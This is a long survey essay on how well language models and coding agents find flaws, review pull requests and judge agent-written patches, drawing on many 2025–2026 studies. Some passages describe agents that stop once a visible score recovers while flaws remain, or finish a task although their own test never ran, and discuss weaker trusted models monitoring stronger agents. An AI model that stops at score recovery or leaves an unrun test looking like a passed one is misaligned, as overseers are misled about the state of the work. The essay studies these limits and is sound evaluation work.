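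The score probably explains part of the difference. When a project has one flaw, the score recovers once the agent fixes it, but when there are several, fixing the worst ones may restore the score while others remain, leaving the agent little reason to continue. Opus 5.5 restored the score in most of the ten-flaw projects but often left some flaws in place. In a related experiment with ten changed hunks per project, 69% of the runs by the older Claude Opus 5 restored the clean score, but only 53% dealt with the flaws that caused the damage. This is a kind of early stopping, though its cause differs from the one Pushkar and colleagues had in mind.

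Agents also did worse on flaws that didn't change the score they could see. In one case, the program assigned labels that were off by one. The visible score stayed at 0.953, while the score on the hidden test data fell to 0.017.

These results are more informative about fixing flaws than about finding them. In projects with up to ten flaws, the best agents changed the code at nearly every flawed place, so most of their failures were bad or incomplete fixes. Changing a line doesn't prove that the agent understood what was wrong with it. Still, current agents that can run code probably overlook far fewer flaws than the models in the 2025 test did.

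### Flaws near the end of a file

A model's chance of finding a flaw can depend on where the flaw is in the file, as well as on how many flaws there are. Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025), in *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, studied this with 794 files from real projects, each with a known flaw of one of three types. They tested six models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each model was told the type of flaw and asked to copy out the line containing it.

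The models were less likely to find a flaw in these files if it was further down or if the file was larger. These two effects are hard to separate in real code because a flaw can be 20,000 characters down only if the file is at least that long. Sovrano and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they moved the same flaws around. They chose five flaws of each type and isolated each one in a block of about 500 characters. They placed each block at different positions, 500 characters apart, in files of 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 25,000 characters, and filled the rest of the file with code from the same project. The longest files had 50 possible positions.

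The models found the same flaw less often the further down the file it was placed, and position had a stronger effect than file size. In the longest files, they concentrated on the beginning. When they pointed to the wrong place, that place tended to be in the first 6,000 characters.

Earlier research on long texts found that models overlook the middle and do better at both ends. Sovrano and colleagues call their result "lost in the end". They suggest, but didn't test, that the models may have learned a shortcut, because most known flaws in real code are in the first 10,000 characters of a file.

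A file of 25,000 characters has roughly 6,700 tokens, so even the longest files in this experiment were shorter than those Pushkar and colleagues used. Yet Llama 3, an earlier version of the model that named 94% of lone planted flaws in C, caught only 23% to 48% of the real ones, depending on the type of flaw. Its precision was between 22% and 34%, compared with nearly 100% in the planted-flaw test. The newer version may be better, and naming a type is easier than pointing to a line. But real flaws are probably also harder to spot than those a model plants on request. Wu and colleagues likewise found that, among planted flaws, all ten models whose repairs they examined flaw by flaw did worst on the most realistic ones. High catch rates on planted flaws are therefore weak evidence about real ones.

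If long inputs cause the misses, splitting a file should help. Sovrano and colleagues cut the files into pieces of 500 to 6,500 characters and gave the models one piece at a time. With the best piece size for each model and type of flaw, the catch rate rose by a relative 37% on average. For instance, GPT-4's catch rate rose from 24% to 40% on cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker put code into a web page that other people see.

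Splitting also produced more false alarms. A piece may contain a line that looks dangerous but not the line elsewhere in the file that makes it safe. Some of the improvement may come from more attempts, since a model that sees a file in twenty pieces has twenty chances to flag something. Sovrano and colleagues picked the best piece sizes after seeing the results, so a team choosing a size in advance would probably gain less.

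Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in a larger study, *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*. They put simple faults, such as a plus swapped for a minus, in different quarters of about 1,300 Python and Java programs and asked ten models for the number of the faulty line. Of the faults the models located correctly, 56% were in the first quarter of the program and only 6% in the last. The programs averaged about 250 lines, so the effect doesn't require a very long file.

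When Haroon and colleagues rearranged the functions in Java programs without changing what the programs did, the models' accuracy at locating faults they had found before fell by 83%. This supports the idea that position matters, but it probably overstates the effect. The researchers retested only programs on which the model had already succeeded, and some of those successes must have been lucky.

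Asking for line numbers may also have made faults late in a file look harder to find than they are. A model that recognized a fault but miscounted the lines got no credit, and there are more lines to count further down. *The Position Curse* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found that even newer models can be bad at identifying items by position. Claude Opus 4.6 chose wrongly 27% of the time when given four letters and asked for the second from the end. Sovrano and colleagues had models copy out the faulty line instead, so their result is better evidence that a fault's position affects whether models find it.

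It is unclear whether current models still overlook flaws near the end. Haroon and colleagues included Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, but the figures of 56% and 6% combine all ten models. No one appears to have repeated either experiment on the models of late 2026. Zhang and colleagues note that leading models now find a single fact among hundreds of thousands of tokens almost every time, so they can evidently read the end of a long text. But they may not examine the end as closely as the rest when nobody has told them what to look for.

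### Long files and coding agents

Coding agents often search for certain words and open only the parts of a file that look relevant, so a flaw's distance from the top may matter less. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, tested OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on 265 known flaws in real projects. Codex found 60% of the flaws in C and C++ and 64% of those in Java. Claude Code found 59% and 82%. For both agents, though, the missed flaws tended to be in longer files.

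One of the missed flaws was in a file of more than 17,000 lines. The program reserved memory for a message but, on one path, returned without releasing it. To notice this, a reviewer had to know that `nlmsg_new`, a function specific to that project, reserves memory. Both agents searched the file for functions that reserve memory, but neither identified that one.

Li and colleagues then gave the agents a list of the functions that reserve and release memory in each project. On the 50 flaws of this type, Codex's catch rate rose from 68% to 90% and Claude Code's from 80% to 96%. The files were as long as before, so much of the apparent effect of length came from a lack of knowledge about the project. Longer files also tend to be more complicated, and the study only observed which files the missed flaws were in, without moving a flaw from a short file to a long one.

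File length had little effect on two specialized tools that combine a language model with conventional program analysis. They reduce the code to a compact map of how data or control moves through it, and the model works with that map instead of the full file. But they weren't generally better at finding flaws. One of them, IRIS, found 47% of the flaws that let an attacker reach files outside a permitted folder, while Codex found 76% and Claude Code found 90%.

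## Pull requests from real projects, and the effect of diff size and context

Testers who plant flaws already know what a reviewer should find, but for real pull requests they have to compile a list of known problems, usually from human reviewers' comments or bugs discovered later. Published catch rates on real pull requests range from 3% to 80%. Better models explain some of that range, but the list of known problems and the number of comments the reviewer makes also matter a great deal. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result so far, with Claude Opus 5 catching 72% of known bugs in open-source projects.

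### Human comments as the answer key

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) collected 350 pull requests from 65 open-source projects and treated the human reviewers' comments as the list of issues to find. Eight models reviewed 100 of these pull requests. For each one, the model received a single prompt of about 2,000 tokens containing the diff, a short AI-written summary of the changes and basic details such as the title. It couldn't open other files or run anything. GPT-5.2 judged whether each model comment described the same problem as a human comment.

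The catch rates ranged from 21% for GPT-4o-mini to 31% for DeepSeek V3. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Large 3 were within two percentage points of DeepSeek V3. The paper's abstract gives the range as 15% to 31%, but the lowest rate in its results table is 21%.

The set-up probably lowered these scores. The instructions asked for four to six issues per pull request, so on a pull request with 25 human comments, a model that followed them could catch at most 24% of the issues raised. The prompt also included only part of many diffs. It was limited to 800 to 1,200 tokens of diff from at most four files, while the median pull request in the collection changed six files and added 158 lines. The added lines alone would take about 1,600 tokens, at roughly ten tokens a line. Kumar does not describe removing comments on the excluded files from the answer key, so the models were probably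 penalized for missing problems in code they were not shown.

A more basic difficulty is that human reviewers don't write down everything that is wrong. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much they leave out, using 200 pull requests from 50 projects in which human reviewers had raised 391 issues. Six AI models reviewed the same pull requests, and 80 software engineers checked 2,145 of the models' comments. This added 1,114 valid issues, for a total of 1,505, of which the original reviewers had raised only 26%. A model that found all the added issues but none of the original ones would have scored zero if judged against the human comments alone.

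The longer key is still incomplete, because it lacks any issues that the people and the models all missed. It also favors the five models tested, since all of them helped supply the issues they were scored on finding. Even so, the best model, GPT-5.2, caught only 47% of the issues. It wrote more than two comments for each piece of the diff, and its precision was 7%.

Many human review comments aren't about defects. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites older research at Microsoft in which only 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect. Reviewers also disagree about what is acceptable. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers approved 68% of them. They knew their decisions were hypothetical, which may have made them stricter.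 Still, a test that treats one reviewer's opinion as the truth will contain a lot of noise.

The AI company Martian runs a benchmark that tries to improve on raw comments by using "golden comments" that people have selected. Its fixed test has 50 pull requests from five projects. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) compares two Claude models on this test. Haiku 4.5 caught 41% of the 136 golden comments and the larger Sonnet 4.6 caught 22%, with precision of 33% and 35% respectively. Haiku caught more mainly because it made more comments. The number of golden comments seems to have grown since, as Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks* puts it at 173. GitLab reports that its own reviewer caught 51.8% in June 2026, ranking fifth of 20 tools.

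Martian also tracks reviews in live projects. According to the code review company Greptile, the catch rate there is the share of developers' later fixes that the tool had already identified. Missing a flaw doesn't lower a tool's score if nobody fixes that flaw, and an unnecessary change can raise the score if a developer makes it because the tool suggested it.

Results that vendors publish about their own products are weaker evidence. Jai (2026), in *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, notes that Greptile reported an 82% catch rate for its tool, while Augment, a rival, tested it on the same five projects and got 45%. Both figures could be accurate, because Greptile's test has one known bug per pull request and Augment added more issues to the answer key. Jai discloses that DeepSource, Jai's employer, sells a competing reviewer.

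### Bugs traced to the change that introduced them

Bugs that people later fixed make a better answer key, as long as the reviewer sees the change that introduced them. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built *CR-Bench* from known bug fixes in large Python projects. For each line that a fix removed, they used `git blame` to find the edit that added it, and from that the pull request that introduced the bug. The AI reviewer then received that pull request, much as a colleague would have seen it before anyone knew about the bug.

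GPT-5.2 caught 27% of 174 bugs that the researchers had checked by hand, after reading the diff and the description once. When the prompt told it to search again for bugs it had missed, it caught 33%. The original human reviewers had missed all 174, so the bugs were probably harder to find than average.

Precision in the single pass was under 4%, but this understates how useful the comments were, because the incomplete answer key counted only the one known bug as correct. A second model judged that 84% of the comments either identified the bug or made some other useful suggestion. The extra search raised the catch rate, but the share of useful comments fell to 66%.

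Yang and colleagues, at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, built a larger test in the same way, called CRBugBench. Its public part has 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects. In half of them, a human reviewer had pointed out the bug and the author had fixed it before merging, while in the other half the bug was found after merging. Each AI reviewer worked as an agent with a copy of the whole project as it stood at the time, and could search the files and run code. It was not told that there was a bug, and it listed its findings in order of severity. It was credited with catching the bug if a majority of three judge models decided that one of its top five findings matched.

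| Model | Bugs people found before merging | Bugs people found after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6 | 64.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6 | 49.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.3 | 47.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1 | 36.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0 | 23.0 |

*Catch rate in percent.*

Opus 4.6 caught 48% of all the bugs, and Opus 5, released about five months later, caught 72%. Allowing ten findings instead of five raised Opus 5's rates to 86% and 69%. A perfect score is probably impossible, because three of the 40 tasks the researchers checked did not contain a real bug that a reviewer could have detected.

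CRBugBench does not measure false alarms, however. Opus 5 listed about six findings per review, of which at most one or two could have concerned the known bug. The others may have been real problems or mistakes, and a team would need to know which before letting such a reviewer block changes on its own.

Yang and colleagues built 800 more tasks from two very large private codebases at one company, and catch rates were also lower there, by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the public projects, but this difference explained just a fifth of the gap in catch rates. The models may have been trained on the public projects, and perhaps memorized some of the later fixes.

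When the agents missed a bug, they had usually opened the file containing it. Across the six strongest models, they opened that file in 96% of reviews and commented on it in 80%, but correctly identified the bug in only 56%. Of the four steps in catching a change, judging and reporting accounted for most of the misses. In one pull request to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a code comment and the description both stated what a condition was supposed to do. The condition didn't do that, but every model approved it. In another case, Opus 5 took the faulty line as its example of correct code and checked the rest of the file against it.

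### Wrong patches that pass their tests

The newest evidence is less encouraging. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models in November 2026 on 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a web framework. Each patch was meant to fix a real reported bug and had passed the tests that a popular benchmark uses to decide whether the bug is fixed. By stricter tests and a later check of the labels, 55 of the patches were wrong and 35 were correct. The models could read the whole project and run their own tests before accepting or rejecting each patch.

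| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67 | 47 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65 | 60 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78 | 64 | 51 |

*Share of the 55 wrong patches that the reviewer accepted, in percent.*

The effort setting controls how much work the model does before it answers. At low effort, Opus sometimes gave a verdict without writing any reasoning, and in all of those cases it accepted the patch. More effort helped all three models, but even at the best setting, 45% of the wrong patches got through. False alarms were rare. Opus rejected two of the 35 correct patches at every setting.

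These patches were hard to judge, since any that failed the ordinary tests had already been removed. Shen and colleagues also doubt some of their own labels, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the bug report may not call for the behavior that the stricter test checks. In those cases, the reviewer may have been right to accept the patch. The reviewers caught a larger share of the patches that clearly broke a requirement, but there were only six. The true catch rate for serious mistakes could therefore be well above 55%, but this sample is too small to show by how much.

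If we take the figures at face value, AI review is still a useful filter. About one in six of the Django patches that passed the ordinary tests failed the stricter ones. If Opus at high effort reviewed patches with the same failure rate, about one in eleven of those it accepted would be wrong. That is roughly half the rate before review, but still far too high for a system that merges whatever the reviewer accepts.

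The test also supports the suspicion that models remember public code. Given only the bug reports, Opus 5.5 reproduced 67% of the lines in the official fixes that it could not have copied from the reports. Remembering the fix did not seem to make it a better reviewer. In reviews where it appeared to remember the fix, Opus accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% in the other reviews. A wrong patch may look right because it resembles a familiar fix, but patches for bugs with well-known fixes may also have been harder to judge.

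### Added context

SWE-PRBench appears to show that AI reviewers do worse when they see more of the project, although one would expect the extra context to help. Kumar tested a basic prompt, a second that added excerpts from the changed files and related code, and a third that also added outlines of the project's tests. All eight models scored lower with the third prompt than with the first. Sonnet 4.6, for instance, fell from 0.190 to 0.135 to 0.122. The paper describes the decline as steady for every model, but the two Mistral models scored slightly higher with the third prompt than with the second.

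Kumar blames attention dilution, in which a model's attention spreads over the extra text and less of it falls on the changed lines. This is hard to believe because the prompts were short. The basic prompt had about 2,000 tokens and the fullest about 2,500, which is half the length of an average AbsenceBench case. The scores also fit poorly with this explanation. Dilution should have made the models worse at noticing problems in the changed lines, but Sonnet's score on pull requests with such problems went from 0.18 to 0.19 when the excerpts were added. Its score fell from 0.22 to 0.10 on problems that depended on unchanged code in the same file, which the excerpts were supposed to help with.

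A likelier explanation is that the added material pushed out part of the diff. The design set aside 400 to 800 tokens for excerpts from the changed files, but the prompt grew by only about 200 tokens, so something else must have shrunk, and the diff was the largest part. If a file didn't fit, the program that built the prompts left out the whole file and still recorded the prompt as complete. Kumar reports the total length of each kind of prompt but not how much of the diff it contained. The prompts are public, so anyone could check this.

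The excerpts also came from the old version of each file, so a model could easily have criticized code that the pull request had already replaced. The declining score combines the catch rate, with a weight of 0.40, and precision, with a weight of 0.25, and deducts points for invented problems and repetition. Catch rates are available only for the basic prompt, so the models with more context may have found just as many issues and made more false claims.

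Zhang, Yu and colleagues also report harm from added context, but that finding comes from a labeling mistake. They used a keyword search called BM25 to add three related pieces of code to the prompt, and they report that this cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 by 31%. The rows for this method in their main results table carry the wrong model names. The right names can be worked out from a second table, which gives the same catch rates by type of issue. With the names corrected, the extra code made almost no difference. Sonnet caught 43.6% of the issues with it and 42.9% without it, while GPT-5.2 caught 45.9% with it and 47.1% without it.

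They found a much bigger change when Sonnet worked as an agent in Claude Code and chose what to read. Its catch rate dropped to 10%, while its precision rose from 9% to 40%. The agent made about one comment for every eleven pieces of the diff, whereas the plain model had averaged 1.7 comments per piece. Making so few comments limited how much the agent could catch, however well it understood the project. Newer agents in CRBugBench also missed some problems because they reported too few, though the effect was smaller. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a more comprehensive list of findings, its catch rate rose by about five points at no extra cost. Opus 5, which already listed twice as many findings, did not improve.

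The better evidence, from the comparison by Trębacz and colleagues, favors access to the whole project. Their model could search the files and run code, instead of receiving a few excerpts preselected by a program. The engineers who checked the issues in AACR-Bench also concluded that about half required knowledge of the rest of the file or the project. These labels are only approximate, though. Given only the diff and the description, GPT-5.2 caught 43% of the issues labeled as requiring the whole project.

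### Larger diffs

Kumar, Bararia and Raj gave five models 100 small diffs with planted bugs and 50 real pull requests that fixed bugs in projects such as React and Flask. The best of the five, Haiku 4.5, had an F1 of 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real pull requests. They attribute the drop mainly to diff size and recommend splitting large pull requests before review.

The experiment can't support that conclusion, because all the large diffs were real and nearly all the small ones were planted. Planted diffs had at most 40 lines, and real ones had at least 20. We can work out how many real and planted diffs each size group contained from these limits and the total number of diffs in the group.

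| Lines in the diff | Planted bugs | Real pull requests | Haiku 4.5's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 92 | 0 | 0.657 |
| 10 to 50 | 8 | 2 | 0.800 |
| 50 to 150 | 0 | 34 | 0.070 |
| Over 150 | 0 | 14 | 0.043 |

The collapse in F1 happens where the test switches from planted bugs to real pull requests. Among the planted bugs, where diff size varied a little, results were no worse on the larger diffs. Among the real pull requests, F1 fell only from 0.070 to 0.043, and the last group has just 14 diffs. There is also a slight inconsistency in the figures, because Haiku's F1 on all the planted bugs is higher than its F1 in either of the two groups that contain them. This may be due to different ways of averaging.

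The real pull requests have a more serious problem. They were the repairs. The answer key marked the lines that each repair removed or changed as the location of the bug, and nothing in the paper suggests that the researchers reversed the diffs so that the bug would appear as new code. Suppose that a program should have allowed a tenth login attempt but stopped at nine. The models would have seen something like this:

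```
-if attempts < 9:
+if attempts < 10:
     allow_login()
```

A good reviewer would approve this change, and the test would count that as a miss. GLM-5 Turbo averaged 0.1 comments per pull request and had an F1 of only 0.008 on these cases. If the models did see the repairs, commenting so little may have been the best performance of the five. The 92% drop between planted and real bugs therefore doesn't show how well models review real changes. Pereira's and Yang's teams avoided the problem by using the pull requests that introduced the bugs.

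Size appears to matter, but much less than this. Yang and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the effect of size from that of other features, such as the type of change and the severity of the bug. An increase of one standard deviation in diff size, measured on a logarithmic scale, multiplied the odds of catching a bug by 0.59. That would reduce a 72% chance of catching a bug (odds of about 2.6 to 1) to about 60% (1.5 to 1). The median diff in this test had 189 changed lines, within the range where Kumar, Bararia and Raj saw performance collapse, yet Opus 5 caught 72% of the bugs overall.

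Other features of a change had effects of similar strength. Pull requests that mixed several kinds of files, such as source code, tests and configuration, were harder to review than those with only one kind. The odds of catching a bug were about half as high when the pull request was itself meant to fix one, possibly because the reviewer checked mainly whether the fix worked and missed its other effects. The odds were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the diff. The overall size of the project made no clear difference.

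These findings are observational, so large diffs may be harder partly for reasons that the statistical model leaves out. None of these studies tested the same bug in both a small and a large pull request, the way Sovrano and colleagues tested the same flaw at different positions in a file. Splitting a large change into separate pull requests is a sensible precaution, but these studies didn't test whether it helps AI reviewers.

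Pull requests also change during review, as the author responds to comments and uploads new versions. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested models and two existing review tools on reviews with several rounds. Both tools had consistently low catch rates. Some models, including Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2, missed many defects because they reported so few issues.

### Combining reviewers

Kumar, Bararia and Raj report that combining Haiku 4.5's findings with those of each of the other models made the results worse, even though a second reviewer might find bugs the first missed. Haiku alone had a catch rate of 29%, compared with 23% for Haiku and Sonnet together.

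That is impossible if, as they define the combination, a finding counts whenever either model reports it, because adding Sonnet's findings to Haiku's can't remove any of Haiku's. Precision rose from 49% to 63%. We would expect precision to rise and the catch rate to fall if the calculation had kept only the findings that both models reported. Whatever the cause, the table can't show whether a second reviewer helps.

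Yang and colleagues found that combining several reviews of the same pull request helps a little. They had GPT-5.6 Sol review each pull request several times, and another agent merged the results into one list. As before, only the top five findings counted.

| Method | Found before merging | Found after merging | Cost per review before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 65.6 | 49.0 | $1.50 / $2.03 |
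| Three reviews | 68.0 | 53.6 | $5.14 / $7.48 |
| Five reviews | 70.4 | 53.6 | $8.07 / $11.47 |
| Three reviews by different models | 66.8 | 52.8 | $5.57 / $6.91 |
| One review with a request for more findings | 71.3 | 54.0 | $1.36 / $1.81 |

*Catch rates in percent. The two costs are for bugs that people found before and after merging.*

Five reviews cost more than five times as much as one and caught about five percentage points more of the bugs. Asking a single reviewer for a longer list did slightly better for less money. Using different models did no better than repeating the same one, although in Song's small experiment with planted errors, a different second model found more. The merging agent may have discarded some correct findings, so keeping every finding would have caught more bugs but left a longer list to check.

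These gains are far smaller than they would be if the misses were independent. If GPT-5.6 Sol had a 34% chance of missing each pre-merge bug on every attempt, regardless of its other attempts, all five attempts would miss fewer than one bug in 200. The combined reviews missed about 30%. The limit of five findings accounts for some of that, but the model evidently tends to miss the same bugs each time. Similarly, when Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of Opus 5.5's reviews at high effort, none of the verdicts changed. With only 20 repeats, the true rate of changed verdicts could be as high as 16%, but running the same reviewer again looks like a poor way to catch the wrong patches it has already accepted.

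### Human reviewers

None of these tests had people and models review the same pull requests under the same conditions, so we don't know how many of these bugs a person would have caught. Kumar estimates that AI reviewers are 20 to 40 percentage points behind people, but this assumes that a second human reviewer would find 50% to 70% of the issues the first one found, which the study did not test.

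In CRBugBench, people catch 50% of the bugs and Opus 5 catches 72%. The 50% figure doesn't measure human skill, because the researchers chose half of the bugs from those that reviewers had caught and half from those they had missed. The researchers found roughly equal numbers of the two kinds while collecting the data, so the split isn't arbitrary. But the benchmark excludes bugs that no one has ever noticed, so the real human catch rate is probably lower.

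The same construction explains the finding that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82% of the bugs. People caught all of the first half by definition, and Opus 5 caught 64% of the second half, which makes 82% overall. The result is still useful, because it means Opus 5 would have found nearly two-thirds of the reported bugs that people missed. However, it missed about a fifth of the bugs that people had caught.

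People and agents also seem to notice different problems. Human reviewers were relatively better at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, and relatively worse at catching severe bugs. Their weakness on severe bugs may be partly overstated, because users are more likely to report a severe bug after a release than a trivial one, which would make severe bugs overrepresented among those that reviewers missed.

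Older studies, mostly from before AI wrote much code, suggest that size affects human reviewers in a similar way. Yang and colleagues summarize research from 2015 to 2019 in which people reviewed larger changes less effectively and made fewer useful comments on them. People also had more trouble with changes that mixed several purposes. Flaws that they could understand only by reading code elsewhere in the program were harder for them too, as an experiment had already found in 2000. Human reviewers are therefore not a dependable backup on the large, scattered changes that AI reviewers handle worst.

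Giving a person the AI's review also does not necessarily combine the strengths of both. In a controlled experiment from 2025, which Yang and colleagues also cite, expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor issues than those who worked without them, but they did not find more of the serious ones or finish faster. The AI's comments had drawn their attention to the places it had already flagged.

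## Work that a coding agent left out of its patch

A diff doesn't show changes that the task required but the agent never made. A reviewer can therefore read every line, correctly find nothing wrong, and still approve a patch that does only part of the task. Models looking for deleted lines in AbsenceBench had the original text to compare with, but a reviewer looking for missing work usually has only a written description of the task.

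Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, tested how well AI reviewers judge patches by GPT-5.4, many of which lacked behavior that the task required. One task came from Django. A programmer using Django can add `__isnull=True` to a database query to find the records in which a field is empty, or `__isnull=False` to find the others. The task was to make Django reject any other value. The agent added this check, in which `self.rhs` is the value that the programmer supplied:

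```
+if self.rhs not in (True, False):
+    raise ValueError(...)
```

Django still accepts 1 even though the check looks right, because Python treats 1 as equal to `True` and so counts it as a member of `(True, False)`. Checking the value's type would have avoided the problem.

The agent also wrote a test that supplied the value 1 and expected an error. The test would have exposed the mistake, but when the agent tried to run it, the testing program found no tests, and the agent finished anyway. Someone reading the diff would see a sensible check with a relevant test beside it and might well assume that the test had passed.

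A reader who knows this quirk of Python could still have found the mistake in the diff, but other omissions can't be found there. If a task asks for two behaviors and the patch supplies only one, every line of the diff may be correct.

### The patches and the reviewers

Guo and colleagues collected 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to resolve real issues (bug reports or requests for changes) in ten Python projects. They judged each attempt with the projects' official tests, which the agent had not seen, and found 101 defective. Of these, 76 were missing work, nine broke something that had worked before, and 16 changed no code. The missing-work category seems to include any patch that failed to produce the required behavior, even if the agent had tried to produce it, as in the Django case.

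The defect rate was high, at two in three attempts, probably because the agent had only 12 turns and a few basic tools for each task. It is not a good guide to how often GPT-5.4 leaves work out in normal use.

The six reviewers were all older or smaller models than the agent, from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4.1. Guo and colleagues chose them because some plans for controlling AI rely on a weaker, trusted model to monitor a stronger one. Each reviewer could accept a patch, reject it or say it was uncertain, and the majority of five votes decided. The researchers used 32 of the attempts, all from Django, to design their methods and kept the other 122 for the final tests.

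They varied the evidence that the reviewers received, and distinguish three kinds:

- Testimony is what the agent itself produced, such as its summary, its log and the output of tests it ran.
- Organized evidence is material that the review system selects and arranges but does not verify. It may match parts of the diff to the requirements or warn of possible gaps.
- Independently checked evidence comes from a test or analysis that the review system ran itself.

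### Unchecked evidence

When the reviewers saw only the issue and the diff, Llama accepted all nine patches with missing work in the design set. GPT-4.1 caught 27% of the defects, which matches three of the 11 defective attempts in that set. Reviewing the agent's full log did not work much better. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B caught 17% of the patches with missing work this way. In a separate test, the agent's own reports revealed 19 of 24 omissions that the researchers had created on purpose. A reviewer that relies on such reports needs the agent to notice the gap and report it honestly.

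Reviewers did much better when told what was missing. Guo and colleagues took correct patches and removed one branch of the logic from each, leaving code that still ran. Without a hint, GPT-4.1 caught 53% of the 15 patches and Llama caught 7%. When given evidence that named the missing branch, both caught all 15. An empty evidence section in the same format did not have this effect, so the gain came from the hint's content. But all 15 patches were defective, so a reviewer that accepted every such hint would also have scored 100%. The experiment shows that reviewers can use a correct hint, but it does not address the harder problem of producing one.

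Organized evidence is meant to produce such hints automatically. With it, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the defects in the design set but also rejected 86% of the acceptable patches. The results were no better on the other 122 attempts, of which 90 were defective. The last two columns of the table come from a version of the evidence that included the official test results.

| Reviewer | Organized: catch rate | Organized: false alarms | Official results: catch rate | Official results: false alarms |
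|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 75 | 98 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 69 | 66 | 96 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 43 | 44 | 91 | 47 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51 | 41 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 19 | 90 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69 | 62 | 100 | 0 |

*Percent. False alarms are the share of acceptable patches that the reviewer rejected.*

With organized evidence, each reviewer's rejection rate was at most ten percentage points higher for defective patches than for acceptable ones. Llama rejected acceptable patches slightly more often than defective ones. The evidence seems to have made some reviewers more likely to reject patches without making them much better at identifying the defective ones.

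In the Django case, for example, the organized evidence happened to contain the decisive hint, a warning that the membership check could behave unexpectedly for 0 and 1. Llama had accepted the patch unanimously from the diff alone, but with this evidence it rejected the patch by five votes to none. However, it also rejected about three-quarters of all acceptable patches when given the same kind of evidence, so its correct verdict here is weak evidence of its reliability.

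Changing the instructions can have the same effect as changing the evidence. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether short functions met their written requirements. Each of more than 700 tasks had a correct version and a buggy one, and the models could not run either. On one set of 164 tasks, GPT-4o accepted four buggy functions and rejected 43 correct ones when asked only for a yes or no. When it also had to explain any problem and propose a fix, it accepted no buggy functions but rejected 120 correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed in the same direction but much less, going from accepting 2.4% of buggy functions to 0.6% and from rejecting 26% of correct ones to 36%.

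The functions were small and the models mostly older, so the exact rates won't carry over to current reviewers of large projects, but the reasons the models gave are still informative. In 14% of the wrong rejections, the main complaint was that the code failed to meet a requirement the model had made up. A reviewer told to search for missing work can always think of something else the code might have done.

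### Official test results as an upper bound

GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 judged all 122 patches correctly when given the official test results. But the same tests had determined which patches counted as defective, so the models only had to read whether the tests had passed, which a one-line program could have done perfectly.

Guo and colleagues present the result as an upper bound, the best a reviewer could do with a decisive check. A team reviewing a new patch does not have that check. In benchmarks like this one, the official tests come from the project's own fix, so they don't exist when an agent is the first to attempt the task. If they did exist, the team could run them and reject any patch that failed.

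Some reviewers still got the answer wrong when they had the test results. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, rejected 47% of the acceptable patches. Guo and colleagues later repeated its reviews and examined 198 votes to reject acceptable patches. In 173 of them, the model contradicted its own evidence, for example by writing that the tests had failed while quoting a line that said they had passed. They recommend that ordinary software act on clear test results without asking a model to interpret them.

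Larger reviewers were not consistently better, but the experiment was a poor test of whether size matters. When given organized evidence, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 caught only 28% of the defects, while the much smaller Llama caught 70%. But Qwen3 also raised the fewest false alarms, so the difference mostly reflects how readily each model rejected anything. When the models were given the official results, their scores depended mainly on whether they read those results correctly. Neither comparison measures skill at finding missing work. The six models also come from different families and generations, and OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.1.

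Guo and colleagues drew many of their tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that experts had checked. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that some of these problems still have official tests that are too narrow or too wide, so some of the 101 "defective" patches may have been acceptable.

### Checks generated automatically

Guo and colleagues then built a review system that did not use the official tests. It rejected any attempt that changed no code and any patch that introduced an error detectable without running the code, such as an undefined name. For each remaining patch, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a test based on the issue and the patch. The system kept the test only if it failed on the old code because the requested behavior was missing. It then ran the test on the patched code, accepted the patch if the test passed, and rejected it otherwise. When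 there was no usable test, Llama made the decision.

The system caught 76% of the defects and rejected 66% of the acceptable patches on 121 of the held-out attempts (the researchers lost the file for one). The published rates imply that it accepted 19 patches, 15 of which were defective. Since 89 of the 121 attempts were defective, a team that merged only the patches the system accepted would have done no better than one that merged patches at random. On 59 attempts by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system caught 80% of the defects and rejected 67% of the acceptable patches.

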